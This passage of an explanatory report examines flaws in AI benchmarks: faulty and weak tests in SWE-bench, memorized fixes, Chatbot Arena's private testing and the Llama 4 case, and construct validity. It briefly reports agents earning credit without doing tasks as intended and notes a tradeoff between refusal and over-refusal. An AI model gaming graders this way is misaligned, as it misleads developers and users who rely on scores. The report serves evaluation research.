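Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 failed patches, 61% of which now passed. Counting these as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each submission, raising scores by up to 12 percentage points. That increase is probably too large, because a looser test can also accept wrong patches. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

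### What the models had memorized

A model can also pass a strict test because it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests require a setting named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

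To test for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task in the set. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, original fix and tests, and let it change its approach over 15 turns. After each turn, another model judged how much the answer revealed about the task beyond what the questions had disclosed. For the strongest cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not leaked the solution itself.

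All three models reproduced details they could hardly have guessed:

- GPT-5.2 got part of a sentence from one issue and produced the exact condition that the original programmer had added, in the right function.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed, and quoted the deleted code along with the programmer's comment above it.
- Gemini 3 Flash got only a task's identification code and gave details of the description and the corrected lines.

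These examples show that some answers were in the training data. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks were affected. Also, a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted may still solve the task without recalling the fix.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each issue to several models piece by piece, without showing them the code. Human experts checked the responses for correct details that the models had not yet been given. Every model produced such details on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

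Models could have guessed some of these details, since programmers often name files in predictable ways. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified. They also did so up to 53% of the time in code from outside the benchmark, so the evidence of memorization is the difference between the two rates.

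To measure the effect on scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the code without changing what it did. They renamed files and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code, rewrote parts of it and reworded the issue.

| Model | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
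| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini model had the largest drop, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization. Where they tried each change separately, renaming had the largest effect.

Unfamiliar names might make any code harder to work with, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. This is only weak evidence that unfamiliar names don't themselves lower scores, because a loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been just four or five tasks. Renaming also removes the benefit of knowing Django well, which a human expert would have too, so the drop in scores on SWE-bench Verified can't be attributed entirely to memorized fixes.

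*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic excluded tasks with signs of memorization from its main scores for Claude Opus 4.7. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model kept a substantial lead no matter how strictly Anthropic filtered the tasks. If the filter catches most of the memorized tasks, memorization is unlikely to explain all of the recent progress.

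### Why the two faults are worse together

Strict tests would lower every model's score if no model had memorized the answers. Contamination raises the scores of models that have, and it lets them pass strict tests that skill alone is not enough to pass, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the function names and messages that the tests require.

Suppose two models solve the same 376 of the 418 sound tasks. The first fails all 82 faulty tasks and scores 75.2%. The second has memorized enough of the original fixes to pass half of the faulty tasks, so it scores 83.4%, about 8 points higher, although it is no better at programming.

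The problem grows as models improve. Once models can solve nearly all the sound tasks, most of the points left to gain are on faulty ones, and further gains depend increasingly on what was in their training data.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the center would also use it on its public dashboard. The benchmark has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, each with a problem description and a list of requirements. OpenAI's contamination test found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

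OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after about five months, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had done another audit. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

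Many of the faults were the same as in SWE-bench Verified. Some tests required details that the instructions didn't specify, and some instructions omitted requirements or pointed models toward the wrong behavior. But the human reviewers also found that the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Aggarwal and Hu, who looked only for tests that were too strict, flagged 35% of the tasks.

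Scale AI and Reflection AI have since repaired the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how 23 engineers spent 404 hours working on faults that AI models had flagged. When the engineers changed a task's instructions to correct a fault, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor its solution tried to solve the task from the new instructions. The engineers kept the change only if the colleague's solution passed the hidden tests.

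| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading program or test environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

In total, the researchers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). This doesn't mean that 66% had been giving wrong results, because many repairs only changed which tests the grading program ran, and the 15 repairs under "Other" corrected no fault.

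Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the 642 remaining tasks, or 99.4%. Newer models account for part of the rise from about 80%, and clearer instructions also make some tasks easier. But the repairs clearly removed obstacles unrelated to ability. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions that the researchers describe in detail, 18 had, before the repair, not been solved by any model they had tested. All the leading models now solve 15 of those 18.

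The repaired benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models. Models may also still have memorized the answers, because the tasks and their solutions were public before developers trained the models. Dan and colleagues block agents from looking up answers during the test, but they can't remove what a model learned in training.

### Tests that accept wrong answers

Faulty tests can also make scores too high. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Seaborn, a charting library. To fix one issue, a function had to handle missing data in its two inputs, but the test covered only the case where both had missing data. One agent's patch passed even though it crashed when only one input had missing data.

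Yu and colleagues used a language model to write additional tests and checked the results by hand. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were too weak, even though three developers had approved each task. They also corrected the program that reads the test results. Together, these changes exposed 169 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct and changed the ranks of 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard.

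The scores changed little. The leader fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with the second-place agent. The standard error of a 55% score on 500 tasks is 2.2 points by the formula Miller uses, so the original order of the top two was never reliable.

### A checklist for agent benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a wider review of agent benchmarks, sets out two conditions for a trustworthy score. The first, task validity, is that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The second, outcome validity, is that the grader passes the agent if and only if the agent has done the task. Memorized answers violate task validity, and tests that are too strict or too weak violate outcome validity.

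The resulting checklist has 43 items, according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of the review. Its items include whether a benchmark's creators have shown that every task is solvable, measured how much of the code their tests cover, and reported statistical significance. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

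Some of the errors were large. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and 38% of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. For these tasks, the grader only checks that the booking database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them and scores higher than an agent based on GPT-4o. In OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a computer, 13 of 46 web-browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

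Following a checklist can't guarantee that a benchmark is sound. One item on the checklist asks for people to verify the tests, and OpenAI had three reviewers do this for each task in SWE-bench Verified. Many of the remaining faults became apparent only when models could write correct solutions that the tests rejected.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, reports that agents also sometimes earn credit without doing the task as intended. Their scores may then poorly predict their performance on real work, and comparing their scores with those of models that follow the intent of the instructions is unfair to those models.

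### The case for keeping imperfect public benchmarks

OpenAI now favors tests that experts write privately, which are less likely to end up in training data. But outsiders can't check a private test, so when a company reports a score on one, they have to trust that the grading is correct. Outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-bench because its tasks, tests and many agents' patches were public. Yu and colleagues could regrade old submissions with better tests, and Aggarwal and Hu could do the same a year later.

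Faults of this size also matter less when the difference between scores is large. Aggarwal and Hu's correction adds at most 12 points to a score, and disguising the code lowered scores by 6 to 14 points. Neither effect could account for most of the rise from 33.2% in 2024 to 80.9% in early 2026, but either could easily produce a two-point lead of one new model over another. Brand and Denain argue that a very high score would still be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized bugs in Python projects on its own, though not that it can design software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still publishes results on 484 of its tasks.

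Dan and colleagues make a similar case for their repaired benchmark, even though the best models solve almost all of it. Many people use smaller and cheaper models, whose scores still differ and go as low as 87.2%. The benchmark can also be used to compare token use. For example, Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved task with one scaffold as with another, and scored only 1.5 points lower. Developers can also run the benchmark after changing a product, because failing a task that all recent models solve suggests that the change broke something.

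## Chatbot Arena: choosing the best of many submissions

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by users' votes. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. A research group called LMSYS launched the site in 2023, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. Because users write the questions and judge the answers, there is no fixed test that could leak into training data and no answer key that could contain errors. But developers can enter many versions of a model anonymously and release only the one voters liked best.

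### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each model i a positive strength π(i), and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j))

A computer program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes together. The published score is R = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀ π, so only the difference between two scores matters:

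P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(i) − R(j))/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead only 51.4%. The method can also compare models that have never been matched against each other. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time.

These scores contain noise, because a different set of voters and questions would have produced slightly different results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of the Arena, calculates that the standard error of a score from n votes is about 347/√n points when the opponents are equally strong, or 6.3 points with 3,000 votes.

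### Private testing

The policy LMSYS (2024) published in March 2024 allowed only publicly available models on the leaderboard, but it let developers test unreleased models under false names. The passage on unreleased models, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the following month, doesn't specify how many versions a developer may test.

Singh and colleagues tried to count the private models that developers were testing. From January to March 2025 they collected 5,864 battles from the site and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. Models sometimes misidentify themselves, so the counts are approximate, but the Arena's operators don't dispute that private testing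 was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with just over 400 public models.

It is less clear whether the operators favored certain companies. The researchers describe private testing as an unstated policy for a few preferred developers. Several of them work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena. Arena replied that anyone could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Cohere says it had never tested privately before it began studying the practice, so those tests don't prove that everyone had known about private testing. Arena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the existing policy was unclear.

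### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model and publishes the one with the highest score. Each observed score is the same true score plus random noise. If the noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten is below x only if all ten are, which has probability

Φ(x)¹⁰

where Φ(x) is the probability that a single normal value is below x. This probability reaches 50% when Φ(x) is 0.933, at x = 1.50, so the best score is as likely as not to be more than 1.5 standard deviations too high. The average comes from weighting each value of x by its probability density:

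E(max) = ∫ x × 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

Here φ is the bell curve, the derivative of Φ. The winner's expected score is about 1.5 standard deviations above its true level, even though it is no better than the other nine versions. The same calculation gives these expected errors for other numbers of versions.

| Equally good versions | Standard deviations | Points, with 1,000 votes each | Points, with 3,000 votes each |
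|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues use the approximation √(2 ln N) for N versions, which is too high when N is this small. It gives 2.15 standard deviations for ten versions and almost 18 points for fifty. Arena's simulation, based on real votes, gave about 11 points for fifty versions with 3,000 votes each, which is close to the 14 points in the table.

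An error of 10 points changes the expected win rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, but it can matter near the top of the leaderboard, where companies advertise small leads. The error shrinks once the model is public, because the company did not use the new votes to choose which model to release. If the operators weight all votes equally, adding 3,000 new votes to the original 3,000 cuts an error of 10 points to 5. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove this error.

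### The simulated gain of 100 points

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from their own simulation, but gave two different figures. In their summary of findings, they wrote that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, but in their detailed account they gave a gain of about 50 points for twenty versions.

Both figures depend on how much the versions differ. For the best of ten to be 100 points above average, the scores must have a standard deviation of about 65 points. A gain of 50 points from twenty versions requires about 27. Noise produces a standard deviation of only about 6 points at 3,000 votes, so nearly all of the simulated gain comes from assuming that some versions are truly better than others. The operators made this objection in their technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, and they are right that the simulation doesn't measure how much private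 testing inflates scores on the real Arena.

In March 2025 the researchers also ran a test on the Arena itself, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models, without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped. The intervals did overlap, and the gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error, as expected from identical models. But the developer could still have published the higher score and gained four places by luck.

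Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B did well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1059 and 1097 on Chatbot Arena, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. A single pair gives only a rough idea of how much versions usually differ.

### Luck, real differences and voters' tastes

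When a developer picks the highest-scoring of several equally good models, the published score is too high purely because of luck. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

If the versions differ in their true scores, most of the winner's lead can be real. If those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each version receives 3,000 votes, the best of ten is expected to score 32 points above the average version, with 29 of those points real and 3 due to noise. The operators argue that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. That is a good argument if the goal is to find the model that Arena voters prefer.

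Voters respond to style, such as a friendly tone, as well as ability, so a version can win because of its style without being more capable. Many people still read the ranking as a measure of general ability. If style and ability contributed equally and independently to the differences between versions, about half of those 29 points would reflect style. More votes would not remove the points due to style, since voters do prefer that version. This effect is also regressional, with style as the noise.

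Developers can also train a model to suit voters' tastes, for example by making its answers longer or more heavily formatted but no more informative. This is the causal variant, because the training changes how votes relate to quality. It becomes adversarial if the developer does it to win a high rank for publicity.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The announcement, which Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*, praised the cost and performance of Llama 4 Maverick and cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but it was not the model Meta released.

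The operators published more than 2,000 of its battles. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When the operators tested the released version, it ranked 32nd. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* reports that it was 15th of 101 models at the time on Epoch AI's combined scale of many benchmarks. The two rankings cover different sets of models, so their positions aren't directly comparable, but neither puts the released version near second place.

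Luck is unlikely to explain much of the drop. Picking the best of 27 equal models would add about 13 points with 3,000 votes each. In Cohere's experiment, only nine models fell within a 38-point gap, so a drop of 30 places probably represents far more than 13 points, although the spacing may differ near the top. Meta's tuning of the experimental version for conversation is a more likely cause. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, and arguably also the adversarial one, since Meta used the score to promote a different model.

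Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena did not explicitly forbid customized versions and that the entry's name included "Experimental". Willison (2025) quotes the Arena's operators as saying that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports him as saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

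### Who gets the users' questions

Battles also show developers what Arena users ask. A developer that runs a model on its own servers sees every question the model receives. A developer whose model runs elsewhere could request only 20% of the data from that model's battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%.

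Part of the difference came from how often the site showed each model. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in about 34% of the battles the researchers sampled, compared with about 3% for the most frequently shown model from the nonprofit Allen AI. The samples contained only 100 to 200 battles a day, so these percentages are rough. Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience.

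Past questions help developers prepare for future ones. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The Arena therefore has some contamination, even though most of its questions are new.

To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. They used GPT-4o to choose between each version's answers and those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the Arena.

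| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, did not improve. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model and does not represent live voting. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its ranking of models correlates at 98.6% with the Arena's. But a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of data, so the size of the gain with human voters is unknown.

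The gain may still be useful even though the MMLU scores stayed flat, because a model can become more helpful to people who ask Arena-style questions without learning more facts. The operators called this kind of optimization "a positive thing", according to The Decoder. The gain is less useful to people who ask different kinds of questions. The researchers note that Arena users lean toward software developers, and that a public sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

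Bansal and Maini (2025) say in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that developers have already used this advantage. Their example is Google's Gemma models, which were trained on Arena conversations.

### The rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues recommended that the operators publish the scores of all tested versions and limit how many versions each developer can test at a time, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its policy of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, explicitly allows several private versions, limited only by the system's capacity. Developers receive the results privately and may withdraw a version before testing ends. They still receive conversation data from these tests.

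Arena now warns readers about selected scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 any model that its developer tested anonymously before release is marked "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. In its first reply, Arena had planned to mark only models from developers who tested more than ten in parallel. The new rule is a reasonable remedy for scores raised by luck, but it cannot correct for scores raised by style, because new voters have the same tastes as the old ones.

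The rules would also make a repeat of the Llama 4 case harder. If a developer wants a score listed before the model is generally available, it must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the score if they differ. The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose a system prompt, a standing instruction that can change a model's style. The October version does not include that permission.

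In July 2025 Arena began giving more weight to less common kinds of battle, so that frequently shown models don't dominate the calculation. This change doesn't affect which developers receive the data, and it can't fully correct the scores of retired models, which rest on old questions. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%, so a retired model that was good at other languages may have too low a score. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. They also found that 205 of 243 public models had become almost inactive, although the operators had officially retired only 47. Arena now publishes a list of retired models.

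Since March 2026, the Arena has also collected votes by turning 10% of ordinary conversations with a single model into battles, and it began counting these votes in May. Voters in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. The Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation to estimate its size and remove it from the scores.

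A separate leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, relies less on votes and uses signs of success or failure in real work, such as whether users download the files an agent produces or ask it to try again. Some of these measures were also flawed. Until September, the steerability measure counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit.

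## Whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after

People can misread scores on tests with an answer key, as they do Chatbot Arena's rankings. Scores on a benchmark called a reasoning test might mostly reflect knowledge, or practice with multiple-choice questions. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is named after.

Researchers can't check whether a benchmark measures reasoning by comparing its scores with reasoning itself, because reasoning can't be measured directly the way height can. Psychologists have the same problem with personality and intelligence, so they study how scores on different tests relate to each other.

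### Agreement and difference

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity) and that tests of different abilities should give less similar results (discriminant validity). AI benchmarks are usually compared by how similarly they rank models. Rank correlation measures this on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

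Here are invented correlations between two reasoning benchmarks and two knowledge benchmarks.

| | Reasoning A | Reasoning B | Knowledge A | Knowledge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning A | 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Reasoning B | 0.80 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Knowledge A | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Knowledge B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1 |

The two reasoning benchmarks agree well, at 0.80, and so do the two knowledge benchmarks. Both labels therefore meet the first requirement. But the four mixed pairs also average 0.80, and Reasoning A agrees more with Knowledge A than with the other reasoning benchmark. Someone who saw these numbers without the names could not sort the benchmarks into the right pairs, so the labels fail the second requirement. If the mixed pairs had averaged 0.40, the scores would support two separate abilities.

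Scores on two reasoning benchmarks may agree poorly because one is a bad test, or because their creators mean different things by "reasoning", such as formal logic and everyday common sense. High agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks measure reasoning, since it can come from a shared flaw.

### What benchmark papers report

Judging whether a test measures an ability requires knowing what its creators mean by that ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The search started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then read those and narrowed them to the final 445.

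Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning the ability has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of the papers therefore had a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities, which is the first step in checking convergent validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

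These percentages are approximate. Two experts independently read 46 of the papers and agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers what papers report, and a benchmark can be good even if its paper omits a definition. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark creators:

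- Define the ability, and measure its parts separately if it has several.
- Keep other skills from affecting the score. A strict answer format, for example, can penalize a model that knows the answer.
- Choose questions that represent the whole task. AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, uses numbers that are easy to work with, so it would not predict performance on larger numbers.
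- When reusing an older dataset, explain its limitations and compare results on the old and new versions.
- Test for contamination and keep some questions private.
- Report the number of questions and the uncertainty of the scores.
- Analyze the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
- Explain why the tasks and the scoring suit the ability.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Its creators present it as a test of informal reasoning, but the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. The creators gave their own model a calculator to reduce the effect of arithmetic. Bean and colleagues would have made the calculator part of the scoring, so that every model had one. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but a claim about logical reasoning in general would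 need more support.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked both of Campbell and Fiske's requirements by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They labeled each benchmark by what its creators said it measured. Four labels were for capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven were for safety, including bias, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the median model, and four more that seemed to rank models by how well the models followed the answer format. They then calculated the rank correlation across models for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

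Benchmarks with the same capability label were correlated, so models that did well on one reasoning benchmark usually did well on the others. But, as in the invented table, the scores did not distinguish one capability from another. Except for summarization, the average correlation between two benchmarks was the same, to two decimal places, whether their labels matched or differed.

Rankings could hide differences between individual questions, so the researchers also tried to predict which questions each language model would get right. For every pair of benchmarks, they compared a statistical model that gave each language model a single ability with one that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of success than an incorrect one. Using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.002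 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks, 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for mixed pairs. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks differ from each other more than they differ from knowledge benchmarks.

The researchers usually limited answers to multiple-choice questions to five tokens, which may have blurred the distinction because most models could not write out their reasoning first. A model that would have solved a problem in several steps had to answer at once, much as it would answer a question of fact.

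Among safety benchmarks, those for refusal, bias and safety detection (recognizing harmful text) often had near-zero or negative correlations with others of the same label. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these are bad tests, because a word like "bias" covers several things that need not go together. But a good score on one bias benchmark is weak evidence of a good score on another. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed far more than gender scores from two different benchmarks, so the scores depended more on the test's design than on the group it was about.

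Refusal and over-refusal were the clearest case of two labels whose scores did diverge. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model wrongly declines harmless requests. Models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. A single tendency toward caution could explain both results, but a developer who looked at only one score would miss that improving it tends to make the other worse.

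Some benchmarks seem to be mislabeled. BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, has questions such as which of two people is strong, when the text says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that one can't tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. This matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias measure that Desai and colleagues found in the release reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

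They also report that benchmarks with the same scoring format resemble each other more than benchmarks with the same label. The evidence for this is weaker, because format and ability overlapped almost entirely in their data. Their comparison covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and a language model graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the other refusal benchmarks, which gives the claim some support.

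### Estimating the abilities behind the scores

If single benchmarks are unreliable guides to an ability, one could average several of them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses a more refined method from psychology, the latent factor model. It explains many observed scores by a few unobserved abilities, called factors:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a language model's benchmark scores and f is the list of its abilities. L is a table of loadings, which express how strongly each benchmark depends on each ability, and e contains the errors specific to each benchmark, such as the effect of a confusing instruction. A computer program searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between benchmark scores. If two mathematics benchmarks are valid, both should have high loadings on the same ability, and a history benchmark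 should have a lower loading on it.

For example, suppose two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.6 on a single ability, with all scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The expected correlation between them is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The ability accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variance in the first benchmark and 0.6² = 36% in the second, and the rest is error. A plain average would weight both equally, but the factor model weights each benchmark by its loading divided by its error variance. The weights are 0.9/0.19 = 4.7 and 0.6/0.64 = 0.9, so the first benchmark counts about five times as much as the second.

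The method can also estimate more than one ability. An average of six mathematics tests and one history test is mostly a mathematics score, whereas a statistical model with two factors estimates each ability separately. Epoch AI's combined index estimates only one ability for each AI model.

Kearns applied the method to 4,395 public models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. In a standard analysis with five factors, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and models with more parameters scored higher on it. Kearns concludes that this factor mainly reflects model size, and proposes a version in which size influences the abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve. In that version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Judging by the tasks with the highest loadings, the first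 involves simple counting and parsing, the second sarcasm and common sense, and the third keeping track of many steps.

However, a version with the S-shaped curve but without model size gave nearly the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, not the information about size. Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The new method had a smaller error than an existing one on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Factor models are a reasonable way to look for separate abilities, but this study doesn't establish that Kearns found the right ones.

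### One general ability or bad tests?

Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks can correlate strongly even if each one measures the ability it is named after. People's height and arm length also correlate strongly, yet both can be measured accurately with a tape measure. Models trained with more computation and better data may improve at both reasoning and knowledge.

People's scores on different mental tests also tend to rise and fall together. In 1904 Charles Spearman attributed this to a general intelligence. According to Kearns, a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac found a similar general factor in 591 language models, which accounted for 66% of the variance in their scores. Model size explained only a quarter of the variance in that factor. In Kearns's own data, correcting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Both results suggest that something besides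 size, perhaps the quality of the training data, also makes some models better at many tasks at once.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability. Their models ranged from half a billion parameters to hundreds of billions, and in such a mixed group the strong models will come first on almost any test. But general ability alone would not make the labels useless. If every benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, two benchmarks with nothing else in common will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Two reasoning benchmarks that also share a specific reasoning ability will have a higher correlation, perhaps 0.90. That gap would be small, but Desai and colleagues found none on average. So even if general ability is real, the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" seem to have added little to it in these tests.

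BBQ's accuracy score is a poor measure of bias even if it tracks general ability rather than reasoning in particular.

An experiment on one model can separate two abilities that always improve together across models, whereas correlations can't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Gemini 4 Carbon was run at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that changes how much the model works through a problem before answering. Higher effort raised the share of groups of related questions that the model answered consistently from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for vision questions. The two kinds of question evidently depend on different abilities, even if scores on them correlate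 across models.

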